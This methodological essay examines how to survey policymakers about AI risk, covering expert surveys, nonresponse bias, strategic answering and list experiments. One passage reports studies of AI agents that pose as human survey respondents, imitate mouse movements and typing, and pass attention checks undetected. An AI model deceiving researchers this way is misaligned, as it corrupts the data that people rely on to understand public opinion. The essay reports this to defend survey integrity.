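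For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted preprints on arXiv. The survey, sent in June and July 2024, asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for probabilities. Researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, which O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

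The 3.4% depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. An answer could fall into as many as three categories, so these three and the 3.4% category together cover between 4% and about 10% of answers. Not all of those answers were about catastrophe, but at the upper end, worries about losing control would roughly tie with malicious use as the most common concern.

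The sample is also less well documented than its size suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people they emailed, and did not pay respondents. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

The third survey is much smaller. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience or publications and got 111 responses. Two thirds of respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". These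 figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

The respondents in Field's survey who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may go looking for the arguments. To predict policymakers' views from this survey, a forecaster would need to know which, because most policymakers have presumably read less of this literature than Field's respondents.

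The highest risk estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities.

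The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, since either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion counted. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. They report that forecasting tournaments, which defined a catastrophe as something like 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the risk by 2030.

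Recruitment probably pushed the estimates up too. The team invited 826 people through channels it could track, and 163 (20%) took part. Most of the other 109 participants must have nominated themselves through a public form or come through professional networks. Experts then rated only the risks they felt knowledgeable about, and people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously. The researchers list both problems as limitations.

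### Why the headlines seem to conflict

Each team asked its experts to do something different:

| Survey | What respondents did | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Gave a probability of extinction or something as bad, at any time | Median of 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Named the one thing that most worried them | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Agreed or disagreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
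| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030, for risks they knew about | 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe |

One researcher's answers could contribute to all four headlines. She might put the chance of extinction at 5%, worry most about deepfakes because they already exist, agree that her colleagues should take catastrophes seriously, and see a 15% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks cost the world $100 billion by 2030.

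The Expert Survey gives direct evidence that people combine these views. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The survey that produced the headline 5% figure also found strong concern about everyday harms, much as O'Donovan and colleagues did.

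Wording doesn't explain all the variation between surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of a Harvard event nearly the same extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience answered two years after the researchers and chose from ranges instead of typing a number, but much of the difference probably comes from who attends such events. Someone who wants to quote an "expert" figure to a minister can therefore find almost any number between 3% and 50%, depending on the question and the group surveyed.

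Forecasters have no known way to convert expert estimates into policymakers' views. The national security professionals in the previous section gave a median of 33% for AI operating outside human control within ten years. The AI researchers' median of 10% was for loss of control that ends in extinction or something as bad. These estimates are for different events, so we can't use them to tell whether officials are more worried than researchers.

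### How far politicians differ from the public

Voters have one advantage over AI researchers as stand-ins: political scientists have directly compared them with politicians many times. Joshua Kertzer, who also worked on the paired surveys about isolationism, collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites and ordinary people. In such an experiment, half the respondents might read that a rival country is building a weapon, and the researchers check whether reading this changes their answers. Kertzer wanted to know whether the size of the change differs between elites and ordinary people.

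Most of the 162 effects did not differ significantly between the two groups. Only 39 (24%) did, falling to 19 (12%) after a correction for running many tests.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They dropped 23 effects that were not real political treatments and merged similar ones, which raised the share of significant differences to 23%. Most of the experiments had little detectable effect on either group. Only 28 clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 clearly changed the elites'. An experiment that changes neither group's answers can't be used to judge whether the two groups respond alike. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has an 11% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find.

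Of the 30 experiments that had a clear effect on elites, 19 (63%) had a significantly different effect on the public. That share is probably too high because elite samples are small, so only large estimated effects reach significance, and these are often overestimates. The true share may be well above Kertzer's 12% and well below 63%.

Kertzer's comparison of attitudes is more useful for AI because it measures what people think rather than how they react to an experiment. He matched foreign policy questions put to 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the American public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap between elites and the public therefore seems to come from the kinds of people who become elites. Guntermann and Lenz found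 an unadjusted correlation of 0.87 between elites and the public in the experiments' control groups, and those experiments covered more than foreign policy.

Public and legislator support for policies can be highly correlated even when the levels of support are far apart. Suppose public support for five AI policies is 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, and legislators' support is 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The correlation is perfect, but three of the policies have majority support among the public and only one does among legislators. Someone relying on a poll of voters would correctly predict which policy legislators like best but overestimate how many could pass.

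O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups picked the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. If the same holds for policymakers, a public poll is a reasonable guide to which AI harms they will find most pressing, but a poor guide to how much they want to do about them. Local officials' answers fit the first part of this, since they also put misinformation near the top.

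Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, also found in five experiments that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians running in highly competitive districts. But voters don't have seats to defend, so a poll of voters can't show how a close race would change a legislator's position on AI.

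### Politicians misjudge what voters think

A second argument for using public opinion is that if politicians simply follow voters, a good public poll would predict what they do about AI, whatever they privately believe. But politicians can only follow what they think voters want, and they are often wrong about that.

The Niskanen Center podcast episode *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) covers two studies. Alexander Furnas found that unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and media figures, assume that the public agrees with them more than it does. Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how much their constituents struggle financially. Earlier research found that elites overestimate how conservative the American public is. Staff are unlikely to correct such errors, because senior congressional aides also misjudged their own members' constituents.

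Marit Holm, the fictional member of parliament, worries very little about losing control of AI. If she resembles the elites Furnas studied, she will assume that her constituents don't worry either, even if a poll shows that 60% of them do. A forecaster who relied on the poll would expect her to respond to public concern that she doesn't know exists. To predict her vote, the forecaster would also need to know her own views and what she believes her constituents think, which public polls don't measure.

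Correcting politicians' impressions of public opinion may also be harder on AI than on most issues, because the public's answers depend so much on the question asked. An official could reasonably be unsure which of several polls to believe.

### Simulated policymakers

Another possible substitute is a language model told to answer as a particular senator or minister. Researchers could cheaply ask it a hundred versions of the same question without being refused. But a model's knowledge of a politician comes largely from speeches, votes, interviews and press coverage, so it would tend to reproduce the politician's public position. A simulated Holm would probably call loss of control one of the gravest dangers of the age, as Holm did in her speech, even though she ranks it ninth out of ten issues.

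Researchers could measure this error by comparing simulated answers with real ones. The surveys in the previous section don't report separate answers for members of the US Congress, so they can't be used to test simulations of that group. Simulations of AI researchers would be easier to test, for instance by checking whether they rate extinction through loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI in general, as respondents to the Expert Survey did. But the survey's results have been public since January 2024, and a model that had seen them in training could repeat them from memory. A fair test would need real answers that were still unpublished when the model was trained.

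## Who answers surveys of policymakers, and who is missing?

Forecasters need answers from policymakers because experts, voters and language models are all imperfect substitutes, but few policymakers reply to surveys. When Jacobson and colleagues emailed every US state legislator about AI, about 2% of offices responded, and nobody knows whether the rest hold similar views.

### Finding policymakers and reaching them

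Legislators are easy to list because parliaments publish their names, parties and districts. Listing officials takes more work, but researchers for Pew Research Center's *Washington Leaders Wary of Public Opinion* drew names at random from a directory of federal officials. Interviewers met 98 presidential appointees and 151 senior civil servants in 1997 and 1998, along with 81 members of Congress.

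Directories of officials don't identify those who work on AI. People in trade, defence, health and competition ministries make decisions about it. A list confined to the digital ministry would leave out the treasury official who decides whether a new AI regulator gets funding, while a list of every official would be mostly people who never deal with AI. CivicPulse avoids the problem by drawing random samples of all local officials. The Institute for Security and Technology avoided it by inviting its own contacts and the people they recommended.

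Lists also go out of date. For *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys*, Heinzel, Weaver and Briggs (2024) compiled the names of 4,949 staff who had led World Bank projects since 2000 and worked out their email addresses from the Bank's usual format. About 53% of the emails never arrived, in many cases because the person had left the Bank. Of the 2,328 people who did get one, 7.6% completed the survey.

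In a survey of World Bank staff, the Bank's security system sent nearly all the early emails to spam folders, and the first two rounds got a response rate below 1%. Replies started to come in only after the team removed some links and reworded the message, and some people apologized for having missed the first email. A researcher who had stopped after two rounds could have mistaken the spam filtering for unwillingness to answer.

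Staff also screen the surveys sent to politicians. *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?* (Morgan, Roman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 survey of the 120 members of the New Jersey legislature. The survey was easy to complete. It took five minutes and asked only for demographic facts, and 109 of the 120 had voted for the law that required it. After two emails, 24% had responded. The team then phoned the offices of those who hadn't replied and learned that members rarely read their official email, which their staff sort for them. Once the callers had won over the staff, the response rate rose to 55%.

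The phone calls came after two emails, so some of the increase may be due to legislators being contacted a third time. Still, 45% of the legislators never completed a survey that most of them had voted for. A long questionnaire about AI would probably get a lower response rate.

Many offices in the US Congress have standing policies against taking surveys, as one research team acknowledged in LegBranch's *Congressional Staff* when it asked aides to make an exception for its study.

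Paying people doesn't reliably raise response rates. Heinzel and colleagues offered some staff a chance to win a $100 Amazon voucher, which cut the response rate by about 3 percentage points, from 8.4%. They suspect the offer made the email look like a scam, or that staff worried about the Bank's rules on gifts. Safarpour et al. (2022) found that money raised response among professionals at international non-profits, though it may have made them less careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's $150 was a guaranteed payment and much larger than a lottery ticket is worth, so neither result shows how it affected that sample.

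### How many reply

Response rates ranged from 10% to 90% in the studies of politicians that Vis and Stolwijk reviewed. To explain this variation, they analysed 342 surveys from eight large projects, covering 58 countries between 1987 and 2017. They adjusted for country and project so that an unusually cooperative parliament or well-run project would not distort the comparison.

Face-to-face interviews had the highest response rates. Rates were 14 percentage points lower for surveys that used both post and the internet, 21 points lower for post alone and 23 points lower for the internet alone. The level of office mattered less than researchers tend to assume. National legislators were about as likely to respond as members of the European Parliament. Compared with members of the European Parliament, response rates were 18 points higher among candidates for national parliaments and 16 points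 higher among regional and local politicians, but only 13 of the 342 surveys covered regional and local politicians.

Response rates differed persistently between countries without a clear pattern, although they were somewhat lower in Mediterranean countries. If Belgian legislators reply much more often than French ones, as they have in past surveys, the average across the two countries in an international survey about AI will mostly reflect Belgian views unless the researchers correct for it.

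Response is much lower when researchers rely on email:

| Population | Method | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey legislators, 2022 | Two emails | 24% |
| The same legislators | Two emails, then calls to staff | 55% |
| Legislators in 26 US states, 2008–09 | Paper survey by post | 32% |
| Legislators in the same states | Internet survey | 11% |
| Staff of 2,049 US city governments, 2021 | Four emails | 13% |
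| All UK local councillors, 2025 | Three emails | 9% |
| World Bank project leaders, 2022 | Four emails | 8% |
| US state legislators' offices, 2021 | Email | 2% |

The figures for the 26 states come from an experiment that randomly assigned legislators to a paper or internet version of the same questionnaire. The paper version got nearly three times the response of the internet version.

Sending a letter can raise response even when the survey is online. In the winter of 2022–23, the researchers who run the European Panel of Local Officials, a survey of mayors and councillors, sent a random selection of officials in Germany and the UK a signed letter as well as the usual emails. The letter raised response by 4.6 percentage points in Germany and 2.1 points in the UK. Each survey completed in response to a letter cost about €16 in Germany and €37 in the UK. The way researchers make contact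 also affects whose views they record, since the people who replied to letters were more often men without a university education and came from slightly smaller municipalities.

The city governments in the table also took part in an experiment. In *What is the future of survey-based data collection for local government research?*, Krause, Fatemi and colleagues randomly assigned the 1,662 cities that had not answered their emails to receive a paper survey, a postcard or a phone call. The paper survey brought in the most replies and was the most cost-effective, at over $25 per completed form. Phone calls worked much better with New Jersey legislators, perhaps because legislators have aides whom a caller can persuade.

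Researchers disagree about whether response rates are falling. Vis and Stolwijk found no trend over 30 years. Krause and colleagues found a clear decline across 176 surveys of local government officials, and a steeper one among online surveys. Both results can be right, because Vis and Stolwijk included only large, recurring projects with established reputations. A one-off survey about AI is more like the surveys Krause and colleagues studied.

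### Does a low response matter?

A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who reply think like the people who don't. The experiment in 26 states offers some evidence that they do. Far more legislators answered the paper survey than the internet one, so if reluctant legislators held unusual views, the two sets of answers should have differed. They differed significantly on only one of ten questions, about working hours. Neither version overrepresented a party or chamber, but both overrepresented older legislators and underrepresented Southern ones. Vis and Stolwijk also cite an older study in which researchers worked harder to raise response rates among elites and found no sign that the people they had been missing were different.

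These results are reassuring for a general survey, but less so for one about AI. Nine of the ten questions in the 26-state experiment concerned working hours, career plans, and the views and make-up of the legislator's district. Few legislators would decide whether to reply based on their career plans, but they may well decide based on their interest in AI, which probably also affects what they say about it.

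Among the more than 100 World Bank staff who wrote back to Heinzel and colleagues, 33 felt they lacked the experience to answer. That survey was about managing aid projects, which was their job. An official asked about losing control of AI has a much better reason to feel unqualified. If those officials drop out, the remaining respondents will be people who follow the subject, including those who worry about AI most and perhaps those most enthusiastic about it, so the results could be biased in either direction.

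Differences in response rates are easier to correct for when researchers know the size of each group. In New Jersey, 71% of the women in the legislature responded but only 47% of the men, so a researcher can give each man's answer more weight. Interest in AI is harder to correct for because nobody has a list of how interested each legislator is. Committee seats, speeches and bills are a rough substitute, and a parliament is small enough for someone to look them all up.

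### 100 replies from a 650-seat parliament

Suppose a parliament has 650 members. A pollster asks all of them whether they agree that people could lose control of an AI system within ten years. One hundred reply, and 44 of them agree.

If the 100 were a random sample, the standard error (the typical gap between a sample's result and the true figure) would be

*√(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) = 0.050*, or about 5 percentage points.

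The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 9.7 points. But 100 is a large share of 650, which leaves less room for error than the formula assumes. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the margin by

*√((650 − 100) / (650 − 1)) = 0.92*

which brings it down to 9.0 points. A newspaper could then report that between 35% and 53% of the parliament agrees.

But the 100 members chose to reply and are not a random sample, so the margin of error doesn't account for the 550 who didn't reply. Agreement among all 650 members would be 7% (44 members) if all 550 disagree, and 91% (594 members) if they all agree. Without assumptions about the missing members, the survey shows only that the true figure is somewhere in that range.

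This range is so wide because 85% of the parliament is missing. If 400 members had replied and 44% of them had agreed, the range would run from 27% to 66%. Otherwise, only assumptions can narrow it:

| Assumption about the 550 missing members | Share of the parliament that agrees |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 91% |
| Their agreement rate is within 20 points of 44% | 27% to 61% |
| Their agreement rate is within 10 points of 44% | 36% to 52% |
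| They agree no more often than those who replied | 7% to 44% |
| They are missing purely by chance | 35% to 53%, with 95% confidence |

The first four rows leave out sampling error because the pollster invited everyone. The fourth is the most interesting for AI. If members who worry about AI are more likely to reply, the missing members should agree less often than those who replied, so the pollster can rule out a majority without knowing how large the difference is. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to reply, the missing members should agree more often, and a majority is possible. It would require 282 of the 550 missing members to agree, or 51%, which is only 7 points more than among those who replied.

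A plausible amount of selection can make a survey's estimate badly wrong. Suppose 65 of the 650 members follow AI closely and 80% of them agree with the statement, compared with 20% of everyone else. The true figure is 26%. If 40 of the 65 reply but only 60 of the other 585 do, then 32 of the first group and 12 of the second agree, so the survey's estimate is 44%. The error is 18 points, twice the margin of error. Weighting by party wouldn't reduce it if the 65 were spread evenly across the parties.

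Polls of about this size are routine in Britain, whose House of Commons has 650 seats. YouGov's *UK MPs Omnibus* surveys 100 MPs a month. Savanta (2025) surveyed 107 for the Publishers Association and weighted the answers by party, region, length of service and how marginal each seat was. Ipsos' *Key Influencer Tracking Surveys* (2025), a price list for clients, offers interviews with 100 MPs twice a year, balanced by ministerial status within each party. YouGov and Savanta call their samples representative of the House. They can match the House on party and region, but whether their samples also represent MPs' opinions about AI depends on who agreed to take part.

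Some MPs answer surveys often. According to the BBC's *MPs earn up to £350 an hour for taking surveys*, 123 MPs completed 1,040 paid surveys in roughly the first two years after the 2019 election. That is about a fifth of the House of Commons, with an average of more than eight surveys each. The real pool is probably larger, because these figures exclude MPs who only answer unpaid surveys. But if pollsters keep returning to much the same people, averaging a year of polls won't remove the bias in who responds.

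### Random samples and convenience samples

Researchers can't calculate a meaningful margin of error for a convenience sample, because they don't know what chance each person had of being included. Many researchers who study elites use hand-picked samples anyway, because they expect a random sample to produce too few replies or to consist mostly of minor figures who have time to respond.

Across 282 samples of national elites between 1959 and 2020, random samples had response rates at least as high as hand-picked ones, even after adjusting for the type of elite and the method of contact. In data on 2,658 party politicians from seven Latin American countries, random samples estimated the average age to within half a year, while hand-picked samples overestimated it by two and a half years. The two methods gave nearly the same results for sex and political ideology.

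That last result also supports using convenience samples, at least for measuring broad positions such as left and right. However, those hand-picked samples mostly covered members of parliament, not a research team's contacts in a specialist field, and nobody tested whether they overrepresented people interested in a particular subject. If the Institute for Security and Technology had invited some people at random from a federal directory, as Pew's researchers did, the answers would have shown how far its contacts differ from their colleagues.

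### Who fills in the form?

A reply from a legislator's office may not come from the legislator. This didn't matter in New Jersey, where an aide could look up a member's race or date of election. But an aide might have to guess what the member thinks about AI, and some of the replies to Jacobson and colleagues may have been guesses.

AI surveys are probably more likely than most to be answered by staff instead of politicians. Researchers who survey elites have long advised keeping the invitation simple, since a politician who gets a detailed explanation may hand the survey to a staff specialist. A questionnaire on model evaluations and loss of control is likely to be handed over for the same reason. The specialist is likely to know more about AI than the politician and to have stronger views on it. Experienced researchers suggested to Vis and Stolwijk that surveys ask at the end whether the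 respondent is a politician or a staff member. This adds only one question, but it relies on aides to answer honestly.

Researchers sometimes use substitutes deliberately. In *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) argue that presidents and prime ministers are often out of reach, and that advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and senior officers can be useful proxies. They also discuss a study of how leaders judge resolve in a crisis, which combined current and former members of Israel's parliament. The justification was that these participants, unlike ordinary people, had repeatedly faced such decisions.

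This reasoning works better for war than for AI. A retired politician's experience of military crises remains relevant for decades, but an official who left government in 2021 never had to make decisions about ChatGPT in office. Former officials also read different briefings, answer to different employers, and no longer make official decisions. Separate results for the serving and former officials in the Institute for Security and Technology's sample would show whether the former officials' views are a fair guide to the views of those now in office.

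Some respondents to online surveys may be AI programs. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys. One part reads the page and imitates a human user, including mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini model, answers as a person of a given age, education and income, and keeps track of its earlier answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

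*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often AI agents answer online surveys. The study tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of those people failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some of those who failed were probably humans who pasted in text.

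Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that gave lower figures. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't check its detection tool.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood lumps together a person who gets a chatbot's help with an answer, a person who hands an AI agent the link, and an agent that operates inside a survey panel with no human involved. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful here. Researchers who survey legislators invite them by name, so an agent is much less likely to sign up on its own than an aide is to paste a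 long questionnaire into a chatbot.

The cost of running an AI agent protects surveys of policymakers less than it protects surveys on commercial platforms. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent built with full knowledge of their tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The same agent would be profitable on a survey that pays $150, so researchers who offer that much need to know who they are paying, as teams that recruit through their contacts usually do.

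A few such answers could change the result in Holm's parliament. If a chatbot wrote 10 of the 100 replies and agreed each time, then 34 of the 90 human respondents agreed, or 38% instead of 44%. The pollster could add detection tests, but at a false-positive rate of 2.4% they would wrongly flag two or three of every hundred genuine members. Ipsos interviews its MPs face to face or by telephone, which makes it much harder for an aide or a chatbot to answer for them.

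## Do policymakers say what they think?

Even when legislators fill in a questionnaire themselves, their answers may not be sincere. Politicians often choose their words for particular audiences, and some may do the same when answering a questionnaire. Giving an answer for its effect on others, rather than because one believes it, is called strategic answering.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only when they have some person or group in mind, think that person or group could find out what they said, think they know which answer is preferred, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Marit Holm, the fictional member of parliament, puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20%. If she thinks her party's leaders will see the form, knows they want a low number and fears losing a committee seat, she has a reason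 to write 5%. She no longer has that reason if she trusts that nobody can trace the form to her.

### Which way the pressures push

Party loyalty can push answers in either direction. Judging by Mathur's classification of public statements, it would push Republicans in Congress towards less concern about AI and Democrats towards more. Suppose members of both parties privately put the chance of losing control of AI at 20%, but out of loyalty Democrats report 30% and Republicans report 10%. If equal numbers reply, the survey's average is still correct, but its results include a false 20-point gap between the parties.

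Fear of leaks probably makes people in government more likely to give low risk estimates or answer "unsure". A minister whose 30% estimate ends up in a newspaper has to explain why the government lets AI companies carry on, while an opposition member could repeat the same figure in a speech. Detailed breakdowns could also identify respondents without a leak, since a table of answers by party, sex and region may have only one person in some cells.

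A respondent who wants to please a survey's sponsor will lean towards the answers the sponsor seems to want. On AI risk, that means giving higher estimates to a safety charity and lower ones to a technology trade association. The bias depends on who respondents think the sponsor is, and they often disagree about that. Blair and colleagues show that people interviewed for Afrobarometer, a series of polls in African countries, had very different ideas about who had sent the interviewers.

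In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, respondents who wanted to please the Future of Life Institute would have given higher estimates of loss of control, given that institute's stance on superintelligence. But a retired general seems to have little to lose by disappointing a non-profit, so the fourth condition probably fails. Respondents may have cared more about looking well informed to the people who had invited them.

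Some respondents might use a survey to send a message. A legislator hoping for a data centre in the district could play down the risks, while one who wants concessions from AI companies could exaggerate the risks and the appetite for regulation. A defence official might hide doubts about American systems from Beijing, or overstate the danger to make an offer of arms control look serious. But with 111 respondents, changing one answer from yes to no moves the result by less than a percentage point, so it would take a coordinated group to change the result much.

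Officials also want to avoid looking alarmist or complacent, and the more embarrassing of the two changes over time. In 2021 an official who talked about AI escaping human control risked looking foolish. After the incidents of summer 2026, dismissing the idea may look worse. Reported concern could therefore rise between two surveys even if nobody's private opinion changed, and a forecaster would take the rise as a sign that new laws were coming. That forecast might still come true, because officials who feel they have to sound worried may also feel they have to vote for new laws.

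### Answering to a person

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that the 16 interviews in their survey improved the completion rate but may have led respondents to give more considered or socially acceptable answers than they would have given alone at a screen. They think this is unlikely to have affected the overall results.

Any bias from the interviews would have little effect on most of the results. If the interviews raised all 16 interviewees' probability estimates by 10 points, the average for the whole sample would rise by only 1.4 points. Bias could matter more for narrow majorities. The red line against AI in mass surveillance had 52% support, or 58 people if all 111 answered. If three of the interviewees chose it only because someone was listening, the true figure would be 55 people, just under half.

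Sixteen interviews can't explain why 96% of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this is also existing US policy, so officials would give that answer whether or not they had thought about it. Other answers fit official policy less well. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, yet only 29% of respondents leaned towards speed over safety. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally considered acceptable. This suggests that many of them felt free to disagree with official policy, although some had already left government and had less to fear.

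A researcher who wants the higher response rate of interviews can compromise by having the interviewer hand the respondent a tablet for the few sensitive questions and look away.

### Checking politicians' answers

Researchers can't check a belief against a record, but they can check some other things politicians tell them. *Self-Selection and Misreporting in Legislative Surveys* (Bundi, Varone and colleagues, 2018) did this with members of the Swiss parliament. The researchers asked members whether, and how often, they had used parliamentary questions, motions or similar tools to request a policy evaluation in the previous four years. They then searched the 9,203 interventions that members, parliamentary groups and committees had introduced in that period.

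Of the 97 members who gave a usable answer, 45% gave one that matched the record, 41% claimed more evaluation requests than the researchers found, and 13% claimed fewer. A third said they had made several requests, but only 13% had. Members who thought highly of evaluations were the most likely to overstate, and those who disliked them were more likely to understate. Bundi and colleagues suggest that supporters feel pressure to claim more, while sceptics care less and forget.

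Some of the 41% were probably telling the truth. The team searched for French terms such as "effectiveness" and "cost–benefit", then read the hits and removed 20 that did not fit. The search would have missed requests worded differently, and the questionnaire counted many kinds of report as evaluations. Still, the misreporting varied with members' attitudes, even though evaluation is a dull subject with little at stake. Legislators who worry about AI would probably also overstate how much they had done about it, so surveys should not rely on self-reported action.

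Janezic and Gallego tested honesty more directly in a survey of 816 Spanish mayors. They first asked the mayors how interested they were in a detailed report of the results. At the end, each mayor flipped a coin and told the researchers how it landed, and those who said heads would receive the report. Nobody could tell whether a particular mayor had lied, but about half the coins should have come up heads. If 65 out of 100 mayors said heads, for instance, about 15 of the 50 who got tails must have lied.

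A large and statistically significant share of the mayors lied. Members of the two major parties lied more than others, while men and women lied equally often. There is weak evidence that mayors who told the truth were less likely to win re-election. Among the 627 mayors who ran again, those who reported heads were re-elected about 6 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 4 points.

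The experiment suggests that anonymity does not guarantee honesty. Anonymity protects liars as well as people telling an awkward truth, and these mayors lied because they wanted a reward and could not be caught. An ordinary survey about AI offers no such reward, so a mayor who would lie about a coin flip to get a report has no similar reason to make up a probability of losing control of AI.

A clean test of candour about AI would randomly assign legislators to answer either anonymously or on the record. Neither the Swiss study nor the Spanish one did this. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes a study of people who aren't politicians, in which the economist Luca Braghieri found that concern about social image made public statements of political views up to 50% less informative than private ones. The effect may be larger for politicians, who have more to lose in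 public than most people.

### Do anonymous surveys solve the problem?

Politicians probably have little reason to mislead an anonymous academic survey. Nobody can punish them for an untraceable answer, academics rarely have favours to offer, and a single answer hardly affects the result. This means at least one of Blair and colleagues' four conditions for this kind of bias is missing. Blair and colleagues also compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments, which hide individual answers. The bias in direct questions was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. It was close to zero for racial and other prejudice, which most people would find more embarrassing to admit than a view on AI.

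The case has some gaps. The people in those experiments were mostly ordinary citizens, who have no public position to be consistent with. Respondents can also fear their own disapproval, as Blair and colleagues point out, and promising secrecy doesn't help with that. People under-report some things, such as being gay, even in anonymous and very private surveys. A legislator who has given the same speech about AI many times may repeat its position in a survey without intending to deceive.

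How candidly policymakers answer also depends on whether the survey is really anonymous. In a confidential survey, researchers know who said what but promise not to reveal it, whereas in an anonymous one they don't know. The Institute for Security and Technology promised strict confidentiality, and it presumably needed names to pay its $150 honorarium. Dietrich and colleagues found that officials sometimes worried about being identified and were more willing to take part once they were assured of anonymity. Officials interviewed for a commercial poll have less protection than those who fill in an untraceable web form, regardless of the privacy policy.

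In an anonymous survey, strategic answering is probably a smaller problem than nonresponse. Fairly ordinary assumptions about who replies in the 650-seat parliament produced an 18-point error, while Blair and colleagues' comparison suggests that strategic answering adds less than 10 points. In a telephone poll, or one that breaks down answers by party, the two errors could be similar in size.

### Asking without asking

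Researchers have several methods for getting honest answers without learning what any one person said. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers who study governance, covers three: list experiments, randomised response and endorsement experiments.

A list experiment asks people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. For example, a pollster could randomly split 100 members of Holm's parliament into two groups of 50. One group reads four ordinary statements, such as "Parliament should sit later in the evening". The other reads the same four plus "People could lose control of an AI system within ten years". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of members agree with the AI statement, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

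A member of the second group who answers "3" doesn't reveal which statements they agree with. But anyone who answers "5" reveals that they agree with all of them, and anyone who answers "0" reveals that they agree with none, so the pollster needs a set of ordinary statements that few members would accept or reject in full.

The method is expensive because it estimates one opinion from the difference between two noisy averages. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is

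*1.96 × √(1²/50 + 1²/50) = 0.39*

or 39 percentage points. The estimate of 40% could then mean almost nobody or most of the parliament. To get the margin down to 10 points, the pollster needs

*4 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 1,540 respondents*

which is more than twice the number of seats. Even if all 650 members replied, the margin would still be about 15 points, because chance would still decide which members landed in which group.

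Randomised response uses chance to protect each answer. Holm rolls a die where nobody can see it. If she rolls 1 to 4, she answers the AI question truthfully, if she rolls 5 she says "yes", and if she rolls 6 she says "no". A "yes" from her could just mean that she rolled a 5. The pollster knows that a sixth of all respondents should say "yes" because of the die and that two thirds should answer truthfully, so

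*true share = (share saying "yes" − 1/6) × 3/2*

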